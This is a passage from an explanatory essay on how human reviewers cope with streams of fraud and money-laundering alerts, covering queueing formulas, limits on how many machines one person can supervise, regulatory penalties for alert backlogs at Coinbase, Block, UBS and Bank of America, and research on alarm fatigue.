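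One controller wanted to take every incoming aircraft under direct control, but another said this "would be a mad scramble". Asking all crews to announce their maneuvers would have flooded the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft would have left two sets of rules in the same airspace. A general warning was little use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?", and another suggested that the incoming crews had a better view on their own displays.

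The group had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to take over and how much authority to take from each. It agreed on none of these and ended up excluding itself from control. Dekker and Woods explain why the choices are linked. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify it, and they must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones are in danger. If they wait, they have time to direct only a few aircraft, and they must do so in detail.

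In Dekker and Woods's view, a threshold alarm only moves the decision about when to act into the machine, so this dilemma remains. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before it means much, and if it is high, the controller takes over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Experience may not teach people the right setting either, because after a close call they tend to step in earlier, which removes the evidence of whether there would have been any trouble. Blocking a payment likewise prevents anyone from seeing whether it was fraudulent.

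This was an exploratory study of six people, and the published account describes one incident in detail. Other incidents in the series confirmed that the three choices depend on one another. The group had no alarm to work with, so the study did not test the claim that alarms come too early or too late. The lack of time pressure may also have encouraged debate that a real shift would have cut short.

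Acting late is dangerous in payments too. In a Brazilian case that Zeimarani and colleagues describe, thieves began forwarding stolen money two to four minutes after receiving it and moved R$863,000 through four steps in under five hours. But a bank can pause a payment, an option that controllers don't have with aircraft. A short hold inconveniences an honest customer much less than a refusal does, so a bank can place one on weaker evidence, as long as someone reads the alert before the hold runs out.

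### Whose costs count

Merchants who use Stripe can choose a preset risk setting or pick their own blocking threshold and test it on past payments, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. They are responsible for the fraudulent payments they accept, so they lose money if the threshold is too loose. The card issuer makes its own decision about the same payment but bears a different share of the loss.

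Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, calculated how fraud losses on US debit cards were split among merchants, cardholders and issuers. Between 2021 and 2023, losses on online and other remote payments over networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose by 1.1 cents per $100 for merchants and 0.3 cents for cardholders, and fell by 0.1 cents for issuers. On smaller networks such as Star and NYCE, which carry about 5 percent of such payments by value, merchants' losses more than doubled, from 5.4 to 12.8 cents per $100. Cardholders' losses rose on both kinds of network, in shops and online.

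A company that bears little of the loss will set a high threshold even if it calculates correctly. Suppose an issuer would bear $100 of a $500 fraud and the merchant the rest. The issuer's threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 100), or 12.5 percent, instead of 2.5 percent. Counting only its own losses, the issuer has enough reviewers. But reviewing a case just below that threshold would cost $10 and save about $50 on average, counting everyone's losses.

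Wrongly declined customers affect the calculation only to the extent that they take their business elsewhere. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) states that people whose card is declined more than three times are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa sells software to reduce declines, and people with many declines may differ from other customers in ways that also affect card use. Even if the figure is right, it measures the issuer's loss and leaves out the harm to a traveler who cannot pay for a hotel room late at night.

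No formula can choose between these interests. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tests a method for assigning fraud alerts to reviewers with limited time. It sets the weight of a wrong rejection relative to a missed fraud at one-fifth and five times its starting value. Someone at a company has to pick one value, and an insurer that picks it for its own claims software gains from every extra denial.

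The choice may also fall to whoever controls the staffing budget. In the Merchant Risk Council's 2026 survey, 29 percent of merchants named cutting operating costs as their top priority in fraud management, up from 10 percent in 2024, and 52 percent expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. The survey included more European and fewer North American merchants than the previous one, which may account for part of the rise. If reviewers' hours shrink while orders grow, a merchant must review a smaller share of its orders and let the software approve or decline the rest.

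## What happens when alerts arrive faster than people can read them

Whether a review team keeps up depends on how many alerts arrive, how long each one takes and how many hours the reviewers work. The backlog grows when the alerts take more hours to review than the team has. Long waits can begin while the team still has a little time to spare.

### The size of the team

The bank with 10 million transactions a month gets 100,790 alerts, which take about 33,600 hours to read at twenty minutes each. A reviewer who spends 130 hours a month on alerts can read 390 of them, so the bank needs 259 reviewers.

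Suppose that alerts increase by 5 percent a month and the bank hires nobody. At the end of the first month, about 5,000 alerts are unread, which a manager might attribute to a busy period. The second month adds 10,300 more. After a year, 181,000 alerts arrive each month, the team still reads about 100,800, and about 475,000 are unread. Even with no new alerts, the whole team would need almost five months to read them. If 0.8 percent of them are true, as at the start, the backlog contains about 3,800 true alerts.

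### Why waits grow before the team is full

Alerts arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do on Monday cannot save the time for Thursday, so a queue forms even when the team can handle the average load. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the standard formula for the average wait in a queue with one server, here a single reviewer:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

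Here ρ is the share of working time the reviewer is busy, and *m* is the average time per case. The term c², the variance of the case times divided by *m*², measures how much they vary. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random. The table uses a twenty-minute average and c² = 1, which fits a mix of many short cases and a few long ones.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, in working time | Average number of alerts waiting |
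|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 3 |
| 90% | 3 hours | 8 |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes | 18 |
| 99% | 33 hours | 98 |

Raising a reviewer's workload from 95 to 99 percent of capacity gets 4 percent more work done but makes the average alert wait five times as long. At 100 percent, the wait grows without limit.

The last column follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a queue, *L*, equals the rate at which they arrive, λ, times the average time each one waits, *W*:

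L = λ × W

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law holds because an item in the queue adds both to the count and to its own waiting time. If a bank gets 100,790 alerts a month and has 50,000 waiting on average, each alert therefore waits about half a month on average. The law holds whatever order people read the alerts in. It also holds if they don't read them, because an alert counts as gone once it leaves the queue. Closing alerts unread therefore shortens the average wait.

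Alerts wait much less time in a shared queue than in separate ones. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), content moderation teams typically assign cases to reviewers at random to keep workloads fair, which gives each reviewer a separate queue. If the bank did this with its 259 reviewers, each would be busy 99.8 percent of the time, and the average alert would wait about 150 working hours. With one shared queue, the wait would be about half an hour, because nobody would sit idle while an alert waited on a colleague's list.

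A large team also needs few spare staff for its size. Under the square-root rule described in *Some Asymptotic Properties of the Erlang-C Formula* (2023), the spare staff needed to keep waits short grows only with the square root of the load. The bank would need about 16 reviewers beyond the minimum of 259. Each of the 275 would be busy 94 percent of the time, and the average wait would be under a minute. If the bank employed only the minimum, one long illness would make the queue grow indefinitely.

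### Hiring, raising the threshold and closing alerts in bulk

By hiring more reviewers, the bank can keep its threshold and still spend twenty minutes on each alert. By the end of the year it would need 465 reviewers, and at $30 an hour the extra 206 would cost about $800,000 a month. If it waited until then to hire them, it would also need about 100 more people for another year to clear the backlog.

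Raising the threshold costs less. To match the original team's capacity at the end of the year, the bank would have to stop flagging about 44 percent of the cases it now flags. It would miss any crime among them, but if its scores are any good, these are the flagged cases least likely to involve crime. The bank can also sample them later to see what it missed.

Overloaded reviewers may raise the threshold themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one case delays all the others, so the rational response to a long queue is to check only the riskier cases and spend less time even on those. This mathematical result describes an ideal reviewer, but if real reviewers behave similarly, the threshold in the bank's records is no longer the one in use. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes an algorithm that makes the same trade-off explicit by weighing mistakes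 on unreviewed posts against the harm from delay.

Closing old alerts in bulk takes almost no work and could clear all 475,000 in an afternoon. It would also discard the 3,800 true alerts, because it selects by age, which has little to do with whether an alert is true. Raising the threshold would save as much work and lose fewer true alerts.

### Less time for each case

The bank could also keep up by cutting the time per alert from 20 minutes to 11. The best evidence on how such cuts affect decisions comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted to a higher pay grade. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual examiners through these promotions.

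Each promotion cuts the time a patent examiner gets per application by 10 to 15 percent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. Using over a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions with that examiner's earlier ones, so differences between lenient and strict examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions.

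Examiners granted more patents after every promotion. By GS-14 their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or about 10 points higher after allowing for years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68 percent. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because examiners have to piece together several older documents. The additional patents were probably weaker, since inventors who won US patents from promoted examiners succeeded less often with the same inventions in Europe and Japan.

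Promotion to the top grades also gives examiners the right to sign off their own work, which might make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions, which don't bring that right, so having less time to review each application is the more likely cause.

Time pressure pushed examiners toward approval because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject has to grant the patent. Later work by the same researchers, reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell, supports this. Rejections by rushed examiners were no more likely to be appealed, so the mistakes were mainly wrongful approvals. The researchers estimated that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

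At a bank, the quick decision is to close the alert, because that needs little or no written explanation. Analysts given 11 minutes per alert instead of 20 would therefore probably miss more crime. The size of the effect may be quite different from that in patent examination, where an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application.

Software that prepares cases for reviewers might save time without hurting quality, but a shorter average handling time doesn't guarantee a shorter queue. Suppose a single reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time with twenty-minute cases, and the average alert waits three hours. A new AI tool then drafts each decision, and the reviewer checks the draft in ten minutes. In 5 percent of cases an error slips through and takes three hours to repair. The average handling time falls to 19 minutes, but by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula the wait rises to almost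 five hours, because the occasional long repairs hold up everything behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand, and only if enough of the cases go through the AI.

### Limiting what arrives

Some organizations can limit the work that reaches their reviewers, though a bank can hardly ask its customers to make fewer payments. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to check submissions. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when the papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement, called the cap a stopgap to give arXiv time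 to improve its moderation, because AI had removed the practical limit on how many papers one person could write.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years. One month cannot show how many papers would have come in without the cap, but the cap did not reduce the moderators' work below September's level.

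The rule leaves plenty of room for growth, since 21,076 people could submit 42,152 papers at two each. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) also noticed that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

A cap also turns away good papers along with bad ones, because it limits submissions regardless of quality. Avasthi (2026) objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Rejected papers count toward the limit, so a scientist whose first two papers are rejected has to wait until the next month to submit a third.

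Earlier arXiv measures targeted particular kinds of paper. arXiv required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, which shifted the quality check to outside reviewers, The Decoder reported. By July 2026, authors also risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A suspension penalizes authors for careless submissions, but a moderator has to find the evidence first.

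### How many machines one person can supervise

When the work comes from machines, an organization can limit arrivals by limiting the number of machines per person. Robotics researchers call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an equation for the number of robots. In its common form, with *NT* for the time a machine can be left alone and *IT* for the time each intervention takes, it is

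fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a machine can run for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the person can attend to six others while it runs, which makes seven in total. But a person with seven machines is busy every minute, so any unevenness makes machines wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time, *WT*, to the equation:

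fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each machine waits 5 minutes for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, with different amounts of automated help for each group. Counting the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The smallest reduction was for management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only three people.

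Drones spent an average of 264 seconds waiting for an operator to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds waiting for an operator who was busy with another drone. An exception queue shortens the first kind of delay, but only for problems that the software flags.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. If that limit applied to its analysts, the bank would need about 370 of them instead of 259.

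Fan-out may underestimate the manageable team size for some work. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Replacing first come, first served with a better rule for choosing which robot to help next also sped up the survey. A surveying robot that has to wait probably loses only time, whereas some of the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment flew into danger.

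The number of AI agents can grow much faster than the number of people supervising them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

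## Bank alert backlogs and the penalties they brought

A financial company that falls behind on its alerts can break the law even if nobody there means to ignore a crime. US regulators have fined several companies for this, and the published settlements describe in detail how backlogs form and how companies try to get rid of them.

### The duty to report and the duty to monitor

The 30-day limit for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) starts only when a person has judged the activity suspicious. A bank that left its alerts unopened could therefore, in theory, meet every deadline, but it would violate its separate duty to run an adequate program for monitoring transactions.

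New York State's Part 504 regulation sets out the monitoring duty for banks and licensed money transmitters. A company must choose scenarios and thresholds designed to detect money laundering, and test the system from end to end before and after launch. It must also document its thresholds and assumptions, specify how staff investigate alerts and who decides whether to file a report, and keep checking that its rules still make sense. Companies must certify their compliance every year, according to *Fintech Focus*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block.

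### An empty queue at Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with more than 100 million users, grew much faster than its compliance department. The figures here come from *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc*, the company's settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). Sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times their January 2020 level, and monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unread alerts, many of them months old, and over 14,000 customers were waiting for the extra background checks that high-risk accounts require.

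NYDFS attributed the backlog largely to a shortage of staff and to Coinbase's inability to predict how many alerts it would get. At twenty minutes each, 100,000 alerts would keep about 256 reviewers busy for a month. Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" them and told the regulator it would finish by the end of February 2022. In April, it reported that the backlog was gone.

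Much of the work was poor. Coinbase's training did not suit such a large workforce, and the company did not properly track who attended. Some contracting firms did not check their own work to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no way to audit those checks. Coinbase had found serious problems through its own reviews by March, a month before it declared the backlog resolved.

In May, Coinbase hired an audit firm to check the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. In July, the auditors reported that more than half of the alerts they sampled had failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96 percent of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and another failed on 73 percent of a sample of one kind. Coinbase decided to review again all of the roughly 11,000 alerts the first contractor had cleared, and in August added about 41,000 from the second.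 In total, it had to repeat about 52,000 reviews, or 71 percent of the three contractors' work. Coinbase had been under a formal agreement with NYDFS since February but did not tell the regulator about the problem until July.

An analyst can reach the right conclusion about an alert and still fail a quality check by skipping a step or recording the reasons badly, so a failed check does not always mean a missed crime. The settlement does not give the number of SARs that the contractors should have recommended. If 4 percent of the 73,000 alerts warranted a SAR, as at the large US banks surveyed in 2018, the contractors should have recommended about 2,900. NYDFS did find examples of possible money laundering, suspected payments for child sexual abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase had at first failed to identify because of the backlog.

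At twenty minutes each, rereading a sample of 186 alerts takes 62 hours, while rereading all 11,000 takes about 3,700. A sample of 20 would have been enough to expose a contractor this careless. If 96 percent of its reviews were bad, about 19 of the 20 would be bad, compared with one for a contractor that got 5 percent wrong. Coinbase could have checked 20 reviews in the first week, before the contractor had cleared thousands more alerts.

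Small samples often miss rare mistakes. Suppose a contractor follows every step but wrongly closes one real case in every 200 alerts. A sample of 186 alerts would have a 39 percent chance of containing none of these mistakes. A bank therefore needs a much larger sample to estimate how many real cases its reviewers miss than to check whether they are doing the job at all.

Closing an alert shrinks the backlog whether or not an analyst has investigated it, so Coinbase's report of an empty queue in April 2022 could be accurate even though much of the work was worthless. To know whether anyone has reviewed the alerts, a manager needs both the size of the backlog and the failure rate on cleared alerts.

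Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on its compliance program within two years. The penalty covered weak customer checks and the late reporting of a phishing attack as well as the alert backlog.

### How long alerts waited at Block

Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. According to NYDFS's *In the Matter of Block, Inc*, the backlog grew because Block did not foresee how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed, and because it introduced new monitoring tools that raised more alerts. The new tools made the backlog worse because Block did not add enough reviewers to handle the extra alerts.

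Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend for or against a SAR. NYDFS examined reports from February 2021 to September 2022 and found that Block took an average of 129 days after an alert to file a SAR, and sometimes more than a year. Investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert. If both averages describe the same alerts, cases spent more than half of the delay waiting for an investigation to begin. Meanwhile, suspicious customers could keep using Cash App. In April 2025, Block agreed to pay $40 million for these delays and other failures, including weak identity checks.

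A company can avoid a visible backlog by giving each alert very little time. According to *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (Kato and Pierson, 2021), three analysts at the bank each struggled to review about 100 alerts a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves less than five minutes per alert. Outside examiners approved the bank's program throughout the five years for which FinCEN later penalized it, which suggests they did not look closely at how much time the analysts had for each alert.

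### Alerts that never reach an investigator

On October 13, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank. FinCEN's $1.2 billion fine includes $750 million imposed by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Another $11.6 million settled apparent violations of U.S. sanctions. The headline figure in *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026), a news summary of the agencies' announcements, includes the OCC's $750 million twice.

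Bank of America admitted in its settlement with FinCEN, *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2026), that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. In civil cases, "willfully" can mean with reckless disregard, and it does not require proof of a bad motive. The violations lasted from 2018 to mid-2025, and the bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late.

Some of the problems arose at the step where an escalation threshold determines which alerts become cases for a specialist. The OCC had already ordered Bank of America in December 2024 to correct its thresholds for turning alerts into cases and its lack of resources for investigating them. An alert below the threshold leaves the queue without an investigator seeing it, and a report on the backlog would not show this.

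According to *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion*, the OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to its investigators. More than a year after the 2024 order, it was still failing to pass this activity on and had completed few of the major steps needed to repair its program. Hiring more people would not have been enough, because the OCC also found that the officer in charge of compliance and the staff lacked sufficient skills, and that the bank's internal auditors had missed long-standing problems.

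Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators also found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other institutions to identify suspicious activity. Each tip about a customer whom the software had not flagged, or whose alerts nobody had investigated, showed the bank a case that its monitoring had missed. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems.

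Its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, provides better evidence that a badly set threshold can leave suspicious activity unreported. In December 2023, Merrill lowered the threshold in its Event Processor system, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Merrill and the bank then reviewed groups of events that nobody had investigated and filed many SARs. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Merrill $7.5 million in June 2026.

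Software can also close alerts after raising them. Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose payment business had grown quickly since 2020, used an automated triage system to sort its alerts. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports the OCC's finding that the system "auto-closed a very high percentage" of them, including some that needed further review. Automatic closing can be reasonable because most alerts are harmless, but it has the same effect as raising the alert threshold, so a bank that uses it needs to sample the closed alerts as it would a contractor's work.

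### Transactions that never produced an alert

Some companies' software did not examine transactions properly in the first place. According to FinCEN's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2026), UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, failed to adequately monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires, worth more than $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. That is only about 55 wires per working day. At twenty minutes each, three people could have reviewed them all, so the volume did not prevent UBS from doing so.

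Until 2021, UBS monitored wires in one type of account with a manual report that it ran once a quarter at best, and only twice for nearly all of 2019. Staff took a dozen steps to query four systems and copied the results into a spreadsheet. In one run, nearly half of the records had no valid account number. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that the report contained thousands of wires and did not reasonably allow reviewers to identify unusual patterns. The spreadsheet also undercounted the value of customers' wires for about two years, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised alerts did not.

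Reviewers sometimes found wires in the report from kinds of accounts it was not supposed to cover. This was a clue that UBS was not properly monitoring wires in those accounts, but the reviewers closed the alerts without investigating, on the grounds that they were "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". In Dekker and Woods's terms, the reviewers handled each wire as an anomaly and overlooked the exception, which was the gap in the monitoring system.

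UBS switched to an automated monitoring system in March 2021 but connected it to an incomplete data feed. In a one-month sample, more than 5 percent of foreign-currency wires never reached the system, and about 12 percent arrived without some information about the other party. After one team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", the system did not receive wires with the new label. The system's monthly performance reports showed nothing wrong because they did not trace the data back to its source. FinCEN also criticized UBS for having no exception queue to catch wires that the software could not process. Such a queue can reveal gaps in the monitoring.

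Late reviews were also less useful. UBS looked into one incoming wire so late that it could not identify the sender and had to file an incomplete SAR. By then, the customer who received the wire had become the subject of a Mexican arrest warrant. In August 2026, the brokerage agreed to a $125 million penalty, which Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) describes as the largest ever imposed on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

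Two other banks had both weak staffing and gaps in their monitoring. In its 2024 order against TD Bank, the OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in transaction monitoring. The bank neither admitted nor denied the finding.

In October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined American Express National Bank $350 million. For a decade, the bank had failed to identify and report on time about $13 billion of suspected trade-based money laundering, in which criminals disguise illegal money as payment for goods. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports that the bank's risk assessment concentrated on its relatively small deposit business and gave too little attention to its main business, credit and charge cards. Assigning more reviewers to deposit alerts would not have uncovered laundering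 through the cards.

A backlog is easier to discover than a gap of this kind because managers can count the unread alerts. To find wires that never reached the monitoring software, a company has to compare the number of transactions in its payment records with the number the software received. UBS did not do this properly until FinCEN was already investigating.

### What companies learn from the penalties

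Banks complain that penalties encourage defensive reporting. The findings against these companies give that complaint some support, since they concern suspicious activity that the companies reported late or not at all. NYDFS also faulted Block for setting thresholds too high. Block raised an alert on a Bitcoin transfer only if the receiving wallet had more than 1 percent exposure to wallets connected to terrorism, and blocked the transfer automatically only above 10 percent. NYDFS objected that any transfer of funds to such wallets is illegal and that Block had no analysis to justify a threshold above zero.

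But more alerts would not have protected Block from the other half of the case, its inability to review the alerts it already had. Given the regulators' findings, a company has little to gain from lowering its alert thresholds unless it also hires enough competent reviewers. That lesson is better than the banks' complaint implies, but following it is expensive because most of the extra alerts will flag harmless activity.

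The penalties are large compared with the cost of reading alerts. At $10 per review, Coinbase could have read 100,000 alerts for about $1 million, one-fiftieth of its fine. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a fine is an expected loss of $5 million. This comparison exaggerates the case for hiring, since the fine also covered other failures, but it suggests that a company would rarely save money by deliberately letting a backlog grow. Coinbase and Block seem to have failed to predict their own growth, and penalties that come years later do little to correct such forecasts.

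Penalties often arrive years later. According to Jenner & Block, Shinhan Bank went more than six years without meeting the terms of its agreements with regulators before it faced civil penalties. Banking Dive reported that the OCC's 2024 order against Bank of America carried no fine. FinCEN fined UBS $14.5 million in 2018 and recognized its "commitment and ability" to correct the problems, after UBS told the agency it expected to have a new system by mid-2019. UBS missed that date and did not tell the agency about the delay. Regulators who accept a company's promise to clear a backlog or replace a system therefore need their own evidence that the company has kept it.

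FinCEN's settlement with UBS includes such a test. An independent consultant must examine a sample of high-risk customers, including some whom UBS itself rated medium or low risk, and then test again after UBS has made its improvements to see whether they reduce the risks. This comes closer to judging whether the program works than checking that UBS has the right written policies.

In April 2026, FinCEN also proposed a fundamental reform of the general rules for these programs and withdrew its July 2024 proposal, according to the accounting and advisory firm BDO (2026). A rule that judged banks by their results would need a better measure than the number of SARs, which defensive filing inflates. Yet the UBS settlement requires the consultant to tell FinCEN how many SARs resulted from the review, including how many concerned government priorities such as drug cartels, but not how many helped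 an investigation.

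## What a stream of alerts does to the reviewer

A company can hire enough people to keep its queue short and still review alerts poorly, because reading mostly harmless alerts all day changes how people judge them. This is usually called alarm fatigue, but people use the term for four effects with different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Reviewers respond less to kinds of alerts that have usually been wrong, and they overlook things that rarely appear. Their attention may decline over a shift. They may also accept whatever the software suggests, which psychologists call automation bias.

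### Alerts that are usually wrong

Much of the evidence on ignored alerts comes from medicine, because clinics' software records each warning and what the doctor did about it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centers. Over three and a half years, the software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

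Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30 percent drop in the chance of accepting any one reminder. By that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 percent at four. The number of reminders accepted per visit would fall slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56.

Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. When clinicians had already dismissed a reminder, they dismissed 88 percent of its repeats.

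Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians accept fewer alerts as they receive more. If clinicians simply get used to an alert, they should accept a new one often at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern, and it was for flu shots, which many patients had probably already had elsewhere by late in the season. The other explanation is that clinicians have trouble picking out the useful alerts from many useless ones, and the effects of volume and repetition fit this better. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Because the study compared clinicians with one another instead of changing the number of reminders, unmeasured differences in their patients could account for part of the result.

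Researchers often treat the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, as a sign of alarm fatigue. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8 percent for drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90 percent.

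These figures do not show how many dangerous prescriptions doctors let through. A doctor who renews two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years is right to dismiss the warning, just as a bank analyst is right to close most alerts. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3 percent to more than 90 percent. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. Even with high override rates, software that checks prescriptions reduces medication errors overall, according to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety research.

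Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They propose measuring it as a large and lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in people's response to alerts that deserve one. By that definition, a bank whose analysts close 96 percent of alerts may have no alert fatigue. To find out, the bank would have to compare the share of true alerts its analysts catch now with the share they used to catch.

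Asking reviewers whether they feel tired of alerts is not enough to show how the alerts affect them. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Things that are rarely there

People miss a target more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in the laboratory in 2005. Researchers have since found it in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In mammography, for example, there are only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

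In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. One condition had about 20 weapons in 40 bags, and the other had the same weapons in 1,000 bags. The volunteers missed about 20 percent of the weapons in the first condition and 40 percent in the second.

The difference was larger among players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game. They found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice recognizing the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

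When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms, according to eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* describes the reverse experiment. When 98 percent of bags contained a target, searchers raised more false alarms but did not answer faster. This suggests that people adjust how much evidence they want before they call a bag dangerous, and that haste alone does not explain why they miss rare targets.

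### Why a good reviewer may demand more evidence

Signal detection theory, which describes how people decide from uncertain evidence, explains this adjustment. Suppose a reviewer has looked at an alert and found some evidence. The evidence has a strength, which is how many times more likely it would be in a bad case than in a harmless one. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are truly bad, *F* the cost of pursuing a harmless case and *M* the cost of missing a bad one. The reviewer minimizes the average cost by pursuing the case only when

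strength of evidence > (1 − p) / p × F / M

Suppose that pursuing a harmless case and dismissing a bad one are equally harmful mistakes. If half of all alerts are bad, the reviewer should pursue a case when its evidence is more likely to appear in a bad case than in a harmless one. If 2 percent are bad, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely to appear in a bad case, so evidence that barely justified action in the first queue is far too weak in the second.

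The table shows the effect on a reviewer who follows this rule perfectly. It assumes that the evidence in each case adds up to a single score, that the scores for each kind of case follow a bell curve, and that bad cases score two standard deviations higher on average.

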